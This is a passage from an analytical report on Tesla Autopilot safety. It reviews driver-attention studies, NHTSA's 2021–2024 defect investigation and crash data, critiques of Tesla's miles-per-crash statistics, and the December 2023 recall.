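A better objection, which neither Tesla nor NHTSA raised in these exchanges, is that each manufacturer defines its own domain, a gap already visible after Williston. Tesla could have complied by deleting the words about cross traffic from its manual, leaving drivers with less warning than before. To prevent this, the regulator would have to set the domain itself, for example by barring Level 2 steering on roads with cross traffic unless the car can detect it. Such a rule would also take Autosteer away from people who use it carefully on those roads, and there were no reliable figures on whether they were safer with it.

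A restriction on Autosteer would probably have saved the driver at Delray Beach. Without Autosteer, he could hardly have left the wheel alone for 7.7 seconds at 69 mph, a distance of almost 780 feet, and the need to steer would have kept his eyes on the road for most of that time. But he could still have used TACC and looked down at the wrong moment, with about four seconds to react.

The NTSB's claim that NHTSA's inaction contributed to the crash is harder to support because it depends on a longer chain of events. Within 17 months of the recommendation, NHTSA would have had to develop a verification method, and Tesla would have had to respond by limiting Autopilot narrowly enough to exclude US-441, although the method alone would not have obliged it to do anything. The NTSB wrote only that the crash "might have been prevented" if NHTSA had acted, and the evidence does not support a stronger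 claim.

In its letter, NHTSA asked the NTSB to close H-17-38 as "reconsidered". It asked the same for H-20-2, saying it had not found that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted. The following year, it opened one after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles, similar to the Culver City crash. In June 2026, NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open, along with H-20-3 and H-20-4 on driver monitoring standards.

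## Studies of how drivers use Autopilot

The driver did not react in any of the four crashes the NTSB investigated. Those investigations cannot show how often drivers do react, because nobody investigates when a driver catches the error in time. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), however, were filming Tesla owners driving in everyday traffic. In this kind of study, called naturalistic, researchers fit cameras and recorders to a car and let people drive as they normally would.

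### The case that drivers stay vigilant

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) reported the most favourable result for Tesla. The drivers studied used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles. Rei, a Slashdot reader, gives the total as 323,384 miles in a summary in *MIT Study*, so about 112,500 of those miles were on Autopilot.

The researchers worked backwards from the moments when Autopilot went off:

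1. They collected 18,928 video clips of Autopilot disengagements.
2. Annotators marked the clips that contained a "tricky situation", a challenging scenario that could in theory have led to a crash. They found 8,729.
3. Several annotators reviewed each of these clips until they agreed on whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

The annotators judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in every case. According to Rei, drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of the situations and responded promptly to it in 4.5 percent. The other 4.9 percent fell into neither group, but the annotators found no slow or missed responses.

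Functional vigilance is broader than what Mackworth measured. The definition quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* covers a driver's ability both to detect critical signals and to choose when and where to let the automation drive. Unlike Mackworth's participants, who could not switch off the clock when it became difficult, a driver can take the wheel before a junction or roadworks. Most of the responses in the MIT data were of this kind.

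The frequency of tricky situations may also help keep drivers attentive. The figures imply roughly one for every 13 miles on Autopilot, far more than one might guess from a system's failure record. Rei summarises the paper's two suggested explanations, that drivers learn the system's limits by using it and that problems come up often enough to stop them trusting it too much. If so, drivers could supervise Autopilot less carefully as it improves. Most of the miles came from older hardware and software, so the result may not hold for later versions that make fewer mistakes.

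The researchers selected clips of Autopilot disengagements, which limits what their finding of zero missed hazards can prove. If a driver doesn't notice a truck crossing the road and the truck happens to clear the lane, Autopilot stays on and the incident never enters the sample. A missed hazard could appear only if something else, such as a crash, ended the Autopilot session, and the dataset contained no crashes. The study is therefore much better evidence that drivers who took over did so in good time than that they missed no hazards.

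The sample is also small for an event this rare. If no failures occur in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95 percent confidence). Zero failures in 112,500 miles is therefore compatible with one every 37,500 miles, which a frequent user might cover in a few years. Drivers reacted to a problem already under way in only about 390 situations, so the true failure rate in such situations could be as high as 1 in 130. Both estimates treat every mile and every situation as independent, which makes the data look stronger than they are, because the same drivers supplied many of them.

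Edward Niedermeyer's critique in The Drive focused on the drivers, whom MIT had recruited through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. He argued that Tesla enthusiasts, some of whom own shares in the company, might drive more carefully for a study that could vindicate Autopilot. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this had affected his view of the work. A commenter under the Slashdot summary, who said he had joined the study after answering a flyer at a Tesla service centre, wrote that he remembered the cameras perhaps 1 percent of the time. This is a single anonymous account, but people commonly forget a camera after a few weeks.

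The paper notes that the owners it studied were unusually comfortable with technology, that the sample had no teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over a longer period. According to The Drive, Elon Musk cited the study as evidence for Autopilot without these caveats. Yet the same article quotes him as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and that the issue is "more one of complacency". Because the owners had already used the system for a while, the study could have missed that problem only if lapses were rare, as the crash files describe them.

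### Where drivers look

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) measured attention more directly in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. They coded where drivers looked around the time of 290 highway disengagements, all started by the driver and none in an emergency. They then fitted a statistical model of how long each glance lasted and where the driver looked next.

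Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were down or at the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving. ScienceAlert reported that 22 percent of these glances lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4 percent once it was off. Drivers also checked their mirrors and side windows less. Their glances at the road ahead lasted about as long with Autopilot on as with it off, so they did not make up for the time spent looking elsewhere.

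At Mountain View, a two-second glance would have used up most of Huang's margin for stopping if it had begun just as Autosteer turned.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of Autopilot, though. The manual driving came just after drivers had decided to take over, perhaps often to change lanes or leave the highway, when anyone would look at the road and mirrors more. CleanTechnica's *MIT study on Tesla Autopilot users highlights eye patterns* (2021) objected to headlines implying that every owner becomes inattentive, and stressed that a change in where drivers look does not necessarily mean they are distracted. On an empty, straight highway, for example, a driver might look down for two seconds without missing anything important.

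A study of 16 Tesla owners looked at what drivers do when they switch Autopilot on. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports that glances down or at the centre of the dashboard rose above 18 percent immediately after engagement, and hands-free driving increased by 32 percent. The researchers had wanted to know whether drivers become less engaged because the automation has been on for a long time. The change looks more like a decision to use Autopilot as an opportunity to do something else, since it came too soon to be the slow decline that Mackworth measured. These results also make it seem less unusual that the driver at Delray Beach let go of the wheel about two seconds after switching on Autosteer, which the NTSB could not have judged from a single log.

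These results are consistent with those of Fridman and colleagues, because a driver can look away more often and still look up for every merge and exit. Both findings would hold for a driver who adjusts attention to how difficult the road looks. This strategy works well except against hazards the driver can't see coming, such as a truck that runs a stop sign.

### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT lent drivers a Volvo S90 for a month to test whether their attention changed as they got used to partial automation. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, uses a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel, as Autopilot does.

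IIHS published the first results in November 2020 but later found errors in how its staff had coded the video. According to its correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

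The larger multiple is less alarming than it sounds, because the baseline can be close to zero. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 29 Volvo drivers, found that every group had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 percent of highway driving time, including manual driving. Tasks that need eyes and a hand, such as eating, grooming or using a phone, took up 12 to 23 percent.

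That study divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice while it was running. All three groups did more of these tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The first two became more distracted in the second half of the month. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

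The third group also had the most insistent warnings, with colours and sounds that escalated, but these may not explain its worse results because the group differed in two other ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the earlier groups had heard mainly about its limits. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two heavy phone users could also shift the average. Reagan said the team could not attribute the differences to the software.

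### A month with a Model 3

In September 2024, IIHS and MIT published a similar study of Autopilot, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers lent a 2020 Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road, then kept the car for a month. They drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention reminders.

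Autopilot monitored these drivers only through the steering wheel, although the cars had a cabin camera. The alert sequence resembled the earlier ones. It began with a silent message to apply a "slight turning force", followed by a tone after about 15 seconds and then more tones. The car then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Sometimes the car skipped stages.

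| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first, silent stage, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a reminder that did not escalate | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time for a driver with both hands off to touch the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80 percent | 43 percent |
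| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Escalated alerts fell by 64 percent while first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent. Drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel and how to end a reminder before it escalated. They also let go of the wheel about 1.1 seconds sooner after each alert. Hands-off drivers took as long as before to touch the wheel, so the reminders must have become shorter for another reason, such as drivers who already had a hand on the wheel nudging it sooner or using the scroll wheels.

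### Why a faster response need not mean more attention

Drivers were supposed to respond to the reminder by applying a turning force to the steering wheel. They ended 63 percent of alerts by moving the wheel by hand, 14 percent with the scroll wheels and 3 percent with a knee or another part of the body. In 19 percent, the researchers could not tell. A driver can do any of these without looking up. Some owners have also fitted devices that imitate a hand on the wheel. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will nudge the wheel.

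Mueller and colleagues also coded where drivers looked during each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time spent looking down or over the shoulder was 9 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share spent looking at the screen, which shows the car's speed and Autopilot's status, fell by 8 points, so the share spent looking at the road must have hardly changed. Activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

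Reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road because they looked at the screen to read them. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. Each reminder reduced the time they spent looking at the road by less than a second, but the car issues reminders when the driver may already be distracted.

About half the first-stage reminders began when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the system often warned people who were following Tesla's instruction. In the Mountain View crash, the sensor had registered Huang's hands while he was apparently playing a game. The number of reminders is therefore a poor measure of how often drivers stopped paying attention. Part of the 26 percent increase could have come from people holding the wheel more lightly as they relaxed.

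The lockouts are harder to interpret. The researchers expected few or none but recorded 16, 12 of them by one driver. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds. The researchers concluded that lockouts deter excessive misuse, and the fall from nine lockouts in the first week to one in the fourth is consistent with that. But the study had no comparison group without lockouts, and a driver who had only learned the system's timing would also stop being locked out. In eight of the nine lockouts where video showed the driver's hands, the driver was touching the wheel when the alert began, so hands-off driving was not the usual cause.

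The results can be read more encouragingly, since longer lapses carry a higher crash risk and replacing a few long ones with more short ones could make driving safer. IIHS accepted this but pointed out that short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The study cannot show whether the change makes driving safer, because it recorded no crash outcomes and analysed only the periods around alerts, which I estimate at roughly a tenth of the time on Autopilot.

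 A driver who nudged the wheel before any reminder appeared would not show up in it at all.

Even so, the drivers changed their behaviour within a week, which suggests that alerts can train people. Mueller argued for safeguards that train drivers to pay attention. A camera that required drivers to keep their eyes on the road would come closer to doing this than a torque sensor, but this study did not test such a camera.

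### Taking over

Drivers who are watching still have to recognise a problem and act. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving. Drivers said they took over when they expected a failure, when the car did something odd such as steering erratically, or when they thought the road or weather unsuitable. Fridman and colleagues also saw drivers anticipate problems on video, but interviews cannot capture failures that drivers did not notice.

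Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers’ response to automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, studied the reverse case, in which the automation returns control to the driver. Their 14 drivers used Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, and had both hands off the wheel for more than three-quarters of the time it was on. The researchers reported in the 2023 journal version that drivers took 2.4 seconds to take over with their hands off the wheel and 1.8 seconds with a hand on it, a difference of about 57 feet at 65 mph. Drivers then glanced back and forth between the road and the instruments, apparently to find out what had happened.

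A hand on the wheel therefore has some value even though it is a poor measure of attention. These drivers also had an advantage over Brown and Huang, because the system switched itself off, while Brown's and Huang's carried on without a warning.

How a system responds to steering may affect whether drivers intervene. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla cars. Owners whose systems stayed on when they steered were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations. This fits the Culver City driver's complaint that holding the wheel sometimes switched Autopilot off. Survey answers are weaker evidence than video, and the owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

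### Which claims the studies test

Of the four claims behind a Level 2 design, these studies mostly test whether the driver keeps watching.

| Study | System | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | Autopilot | Keeps watching; notices a failure, if it leads to a takeover |
| Morando and colleagues | Autopilot | Keeps watching |
| *Visual attention and steering wheel control* | Autopilot | Keeps watching |
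| Reagan and colleagues | Volvo Pilot Assist | Keeps watching, over a month |
| Mueller and colleagues | Autopilot | Keeps watching, around alerts, over a month |
| Nordhoff and De Winter | Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | Notices a failure, by the driver's own account |
| Gershon and colleagues | Super Cruise | Has time to act, once the system has switched off |

Surveys come closest to testing whether drivers know they must stay attentive. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* describes an IIHS survey in which regular users of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on. They may still have understood their role, since people also text in ordinary cars while knowing that they should not.

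The month-long studies are better evidence on this point. Their participants had each received about 90 minutes of individual training, more than most buyers get, and many still turned to other tasks. Ignorance of the rules is therefore unlikely to be the main reason drivers stop watching the road, and a clearer manual is unlikely to be enough to keep them watching.

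## NHTSA's second Autopilot investigation, 2021–2024

NHTSA opened a second defect investigation of Autopilot, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, fourteen months after telling the NTSB that it saw no need for one. The opening notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (NHTSA, 2021), lists eleven crashes since January 2018, the earliest in Culver City, in which a Tesla using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one.

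Most of these crashes happened after dark, at scenes marked with emergency lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. Emergency crews mark scenes so that drivers will notice them, whereas a crossing truck can take a driver by surprise. NHTSA therefore planned to examine how Tesla monitored and enforced driver engagement, what the car could detect, and where Autopilot would run. The investigation covered about 765,000 cars, compared with 43,781 in the first.

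NHTSA sent questions to Tesla and twelve other manufacturers. In October it also asked Tesla about software updates meant to help its cars recognise emergency lights in the dark. Such updates might prevent crashes with emergency vehicles, but they would not help a driver who had stopped watching the road avoid other obstacles.

### Hands on the wheel and no reaction

On 8 June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then the agency had added six crashes to the original eleven and dropped one, in which the parked vehicle was out of traffic with its lights off. Fortune (2022) described an engineering analysis as the final stage of an investigation and said that NHTSA usually reaches a decision within a year, but this one took almost two.

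All 16 remaining crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla recommended for Autopilot. In the cases with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds, according to the upgrade notice, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Forward collision warning activated in most of the crashes, but only just before impact, and automatic braking intervened in about half. Autopilot switched itself off less than a second before impact, on average.

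NHTSA had detailed data for eleven of the crashes. No driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet every car had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no engagement alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none during their final period on Autopilot. Elsewhere in the notice, NHTSA says that only two drivers received an alert in the last five minutes, which is hard to reconcile with that count. The agency concluded that most of the drivers appeared to be complying with Tesla's monitoring.

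These drivers could comply without paying attention, as Huang apparently had, because a hand resting on the wheel satisfied the torque sensor. Some may even have seen the lights and waited for the car to brake, a mistake the sensor also could not have detected.

NHTSA also reviewed 191 crashes of other kinds and set aside 85 because of other road users' actions, other external factors or inconclusive data. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was the driver's failure to intervene effectively or at all. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with junctions. In 37 of 43 crashes with full logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. This is weaker evidence than the eleven emergency-scene crashes provide, because the 37 would include any drivers who grabbed the wheel in alarm.

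### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that analysts examined in detail the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, using video, event data recorders and car logs. The other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, came from crash reports that a federal order had required manufacturers to file since 2021. For these, the analysts relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video or logs for only some.

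| Category | Detailed analysis | Mandatory reports | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal: the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent override of Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little data to decide | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
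| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| **Total** | **446** | **510** | **956** | **29** |

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and based its findings on 467 of them, which were frontal, loss-of-traction and override crashes. It identified patterns in the 467 but did not prove what caused each crash, so neither total is a count of crashes caused by Autopilot. Excluding a crash did not mean Autopilot played no part, since in 131 cases the analysts could not tell whether it had. The 75 crashes involving Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version, should be counted separately.

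All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and they killed 14 people. The share of crashes that were frontal fell from 32 percent in the detailed set to 13 percent in the mandatory reports, while the number of frontal crashes per year roughly doubled. Neither change is much evidence of how safe the cars were, because Tesla had more cars on the road by 2022 and compulsory reporting brought in crashes that NHTSA might not have heard about before.

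### How long the hazard was visible

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed set, NHTSA could measure how long before impact an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share | Distance covered at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 950 feet or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 480 to 950 feet |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 190 to 480 feet |
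| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Under 190 feet |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Under the braking assumptions used for the earlier crashes, a car traveling at 65 mph needs about 345 feet to stop, a distance it covers in 3.6 seconds at that speed. Five seconds would have been enough to stop for a stationary hazard. Some drivers who had two to five seconds could also have stopped, and others could only have slowed down.

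When it closed the case, NHTSA said that an attentive driver would have had adequate time "to avoid or mitigate" the collision in all 211 frontal crashes. That wording could include crashes that a driver could have made less severe but not prevented. Eight of the measured crashes gave the driver less than two seconds, and 102 of the 211 have no published timing. A hazard can also be visible before it is obviously a threat, as with the truck waiting to turn at Williston. The best-supported finding is that a little over half of the measured crashes gave the driver plenty of time.

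NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent, the driver steered that late or not at all. Together, these figures mean that at least 60 percent of the drivers neither braked nor steered before the last second.

Long lapses in attention happened repeatedly in these crashes, including among drivers who met Tesla's monitoring criteria. Like the NTSB's cases, the crashes cannot show how often Autopilot users fail to react.

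One of NHTSA's examples closely resembles the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a 2023 Model Y on a rural highway near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

### Skids and accidental overrides

Inattention explains the other two categories less well. In the loss-of-traction crashes, the car was using Autosteer in slippery conditions, often on a wet road, when it lost grip and left its lane almost immediately. Even an attentive driver might not have corrected such a skid. Keeping Autopilot off in conditions where Tesla advised against using it would have been a more useful safeguard.

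In the override crashes, the driver appears to have switched off Autosteer without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer, but TACC kept the car at speed, and it drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 crashes in the detailed set, the impact came less than five seconds after the override. Tesla's choice of sensor may have contributed, since drivers had to apply some force to the wheel to satisfy the monitoring, but too much force turned Autosteer off. These drivers needed a clear signal that they had to steer again.

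### A weak monitor on a permissive system

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems on points including how they kept drivers engaged, where they would run, how easily drivers could switch them on and how much control they took. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with permissive operation.

Weak monitoring may do little harm if a system keeps its lane poorly, because the driver must keep correcting it. A system that steers well on almost any road gives drivers more reason to look away, so it needs stronger monitoring. According to NHTSA's closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it more than its peers because it took more control and was easier to switch on.

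The agency also criticised how Autopilot responded to a driver's steering. The wheel resisted manual corrections, and a successful correction switched Autosteer off, so a driver who steered slightly away from a truck then had to switch it back on. NHTSA thought this design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems it tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed on their own.

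NHTSA's last point was the name. Other manufacturers used words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply shared work, whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. The agency thought this might lead drivers to trust the system too much. (Courts and state regulators have also considered the name.)

NHTSA's account does not name the other cars or give their scores, so outsiders cannot check how much Tesla differed from them. NHTSA also did not base its argument about the name "Autopilot" on a test of what drivers believed. Its evidence on steering is stronger because it comes from how the cars behaved when NHTSA tested them.

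Raw crash counts would have been a poor basis for the comparison. When NHTSA released the first mandatory reports in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the reported Level 2 crashes, or 69.6 percent. Streetsblog California (2022) noted that nobody knew what share of such cars Tesla had made or how far their owners drove. Tesla also learns of many crashes automatically from its cars, while most of its competitors told NHTSA they rely mainly on customers' claims. NHTSA said this did not fully explain the difference, but it relied on the circumstances of individual crashes instead of the counts.

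### Tesla's miles-per-crash figures

Tesla's best-known defence of Autopilot is statistical. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), first posted on X on 11 December 2023, the day before the company filed its recall, called the evidence that its systems save lives "incontrovertible". The company argued that drivers remained in control at all times, that it monitored them by both wheel torque and camera, and that withholding such systems would be morally indefensible. It has continued to publish figures. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) gives later figures for Autopilot, and Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives figures from October 2026 for Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

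| Period | System | Miles per crash, system on | Miles per crash, other Tesla driving | Tesla's US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | Autopilot | 4.85 million | 1.40 million | 652,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Autopilot | 6.36 million | 993,000 | About 700,000 |
| Twelve months, reported October 2026 | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6.01 million | 2.03 million, with active safety features | 660,000 |

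By these figures, a Tesla on Autopilot in late 2022 went more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US car, and more than three times as far as a Tesla without it. Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deploys. Under the method InsideEVs quotes, a crash counts against Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, so the last-second shut-offs at emergency scenes would not exclude those crashes from Autopilot's count.

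The comparison with the US average is the weakest part of the case. NHTSA found that an airbag deploys in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. If Tesla's US figure of 652,000 miles per crash covers all police-reported crashes, the figure for airbag crashes alone would be about 3.6 million, and Autopilot's advantage would shrink from more than seven times to about 1.3 times. This is only a rough correction, since Tesla also counts crashes in which only a seat-belt pretensioner fires. Tesla now estimates the US average from crashes in which a passenger vehicle was towed away, which it considers closest in severity to those it counts.

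In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Koopman (2025) criticized that baseline because it still includes cars towed without an airbag deployment. Koopman also pointed out that the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have. Comparing Teslas with the system on to Teslas with it off is more useful.

Unreported crashes affect every version of these statistics. A Tesla can report a crash automatically only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that this system had never reported. Koopman wrote that he knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. The ratio between the crash rates with Autopilot on and off would hardly change if reports were equally likely to be lost in both cases. But crashes at highway speed are probably more likely to destroy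 an antenna, and drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, so the missing data may well make Autopilot look safer than it is.

The five-second window may also leave out relevant crashes. In up to 12 of NHTSA's 55 detailed override cases, the car crashed five seconds or more after the driver had unknowingly switched off Autosteer. The federal reporting order uses a 30-second window.

### Adjusting for road type

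Cars crash less often per mile on freeways, where drivers use Autopilot most. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of Autopilot's lower crash rate this explains. Tesla's reports gave no breakdown by road type at the time, so he took the share of miles on each type from the MIT study of Tesla drivers. In that study, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, which he treated as freeways, compared with 30 percent of miles driven without Autopilot. In a national study that recorded about 3,500 drivers, the crash rate was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

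The calculation for the first quarter of 2021 works as follows:

1. Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot, and 48.8 for driving with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.
2. If *f* is Autopilot's freeway crash rate, then 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, which gives *f* = 22.3.
3. With the national mix of 28 percent freeway and 72 percent other roads, the rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3, or about 38.6.
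4. The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5.

Autopilot's advantage for that quarter falls from 51 percent to 22 percent. Averaged over eleven quarters from mid-2018, it falls from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two of those quarters Autopilot's adjusted rate was higher. Goodall also adjusted for the age of Tesla owners, who are mostly in lower-risk age groups. This raised the estimated rates by about 11 percent, but it matters mainly for comparisons with non-Tesla cars.

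The 10 percent figure depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which Goodall took from severe and police-reportable crashes because they seemed closest to Tesla's definition. The table applies other possible ratios to the same averages.

| Crash rate on other roads, relative to freeways | Source of the ratio | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | National study, airbag crashes only | 47 percent lower than without it |
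| 2.01 | National study, severe and police-reportable crashes | 10 percent lower |
| 2.97 | Tesla's US baseline, November 2025 | 18 percent higher |

The lowest ratio is based on only about nine airbag crashes, so it deserves little weight. The highest comes from figures Koopman quotes, and Tesla says it splits its US baseline by road type using the record of its own manually driven cars. That makes that ratio relevant, although the cars are newer and Tesla's definition of a highway may differ from Goodall's. Autopilot may lower the crash rate or raise it, and the MIT data on where people used it came from only 28 cars, mostly driven around Boston. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before lane changes and exits, so even on a freeway it drives the easier miles.

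Tesla's revisions make the figures even harder to interpret. In January 2023, it merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without. The merged rate should fall between the two original rates, but Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that it was higher than both in most quarters. It should also have been close to the rate with active safety features, because automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. For the first quarter of 2021, the original rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without, and the merged rate was 101.6. The published Autopilot rate fell to 21.6, so Autopilot's apparent advantage grew from about twofold to almost fivefold. Tesla attributed its corrections to double counting, invalid mileage records and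 events in which no restraint had deployed, but these do not explain why the merged rate was so high.

Tesla has since published more detail, but for Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Article 39*, its submission to European regulators, reports major-collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the class of road. Separating the results by road class answers much of the objection about road type. Tesla acknowledges in the submission that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results are not causal estimates. They also concern a newer system with different monitoring, so they cannot establish how safe Autopilot was before the recall.

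Even a favourable average would not have rebutted NHTSA's case, because the legal test concerns the risk from the defect. A system can prevent many ordinary collisions and still have a defect that leads to avoidable ones.

### From "no defect" to a "critical safety gap"

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024, when it covered 2,031,220 cars. The agency concluded that the mismatch between weak driver monitoring and permissive operation had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and that this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In 2017, NHTSA had thought Tesla appeared to have dealt with foreseeable misuse.

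The law had not changed between the two investigations. NHTSA wrote in 2022 that misuse by a driver "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", the principle it had already cited in 2017. But it had far better evidence the second time, including hundreds of crashes with logs or video. It also compared how different manufacturers kept drivers engaged, whereas its 2017 comparison had covered only braking. And it judged Autopilot's driver monitoring by whether drivers were attentive when they needed to be, which it had not measured in 2017.

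NHTSA also reported different crash timings in the two investigations. In 2017, it found that most Autopilot crashes developed in less than three or four seconds, while in 2024 it found that drivers had at least five seconds to react in more than half of the crashes it measured. The earlier set included many crashes in which another car cut in, while the later timings came only from frontal crashes that remained after NHTSA had removed those where another driver was at fault, so the difference does not show that drivers became less attentive.

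NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December the company filed a recall of every car with Autopilot, so NHTSA never had to prove its case in court. The agency did not specify how closely Tesla had to monitor drivers or how far it had to limit where Autopilot could be used. On the day it closed the investigation, it opened a recall query to find out whether Tesla's remedy had worked.

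## The December 2023 recall

In late 2023, NHTSA told Tesla its tentative conclusions from the second investigation and said it expected a recall. Tesla proposed changes to its software. The outcome was recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars. That was nearly every car Tesla had sold in the United States since it activated Autopilot in 2015, according to Fortune (2023).

### Seven weeks of meetings

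Most of the dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the form Tesla used to notify NHTSA of the defect. The November date comes from Tessie's *Version 2023.44.1* (2023), a copy of Tesla's release notes on a site that tracks the company's software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA and Tesla hold the first of several meetings on the agency's tentative conclusions |
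| 22 November | Tesla releases software with a "single pull" option, later one of the five recall changes |
| 4 December | The meetings end |
| 5 December | Tesla decides to carry out a recall |
| 7 December | From midday, new cars leave the factory with the remedy installed |
| 12 December | Tesla files the recall and begins sending the update |
| 10 February 2024 | Tesla begins notifying owners by letter |

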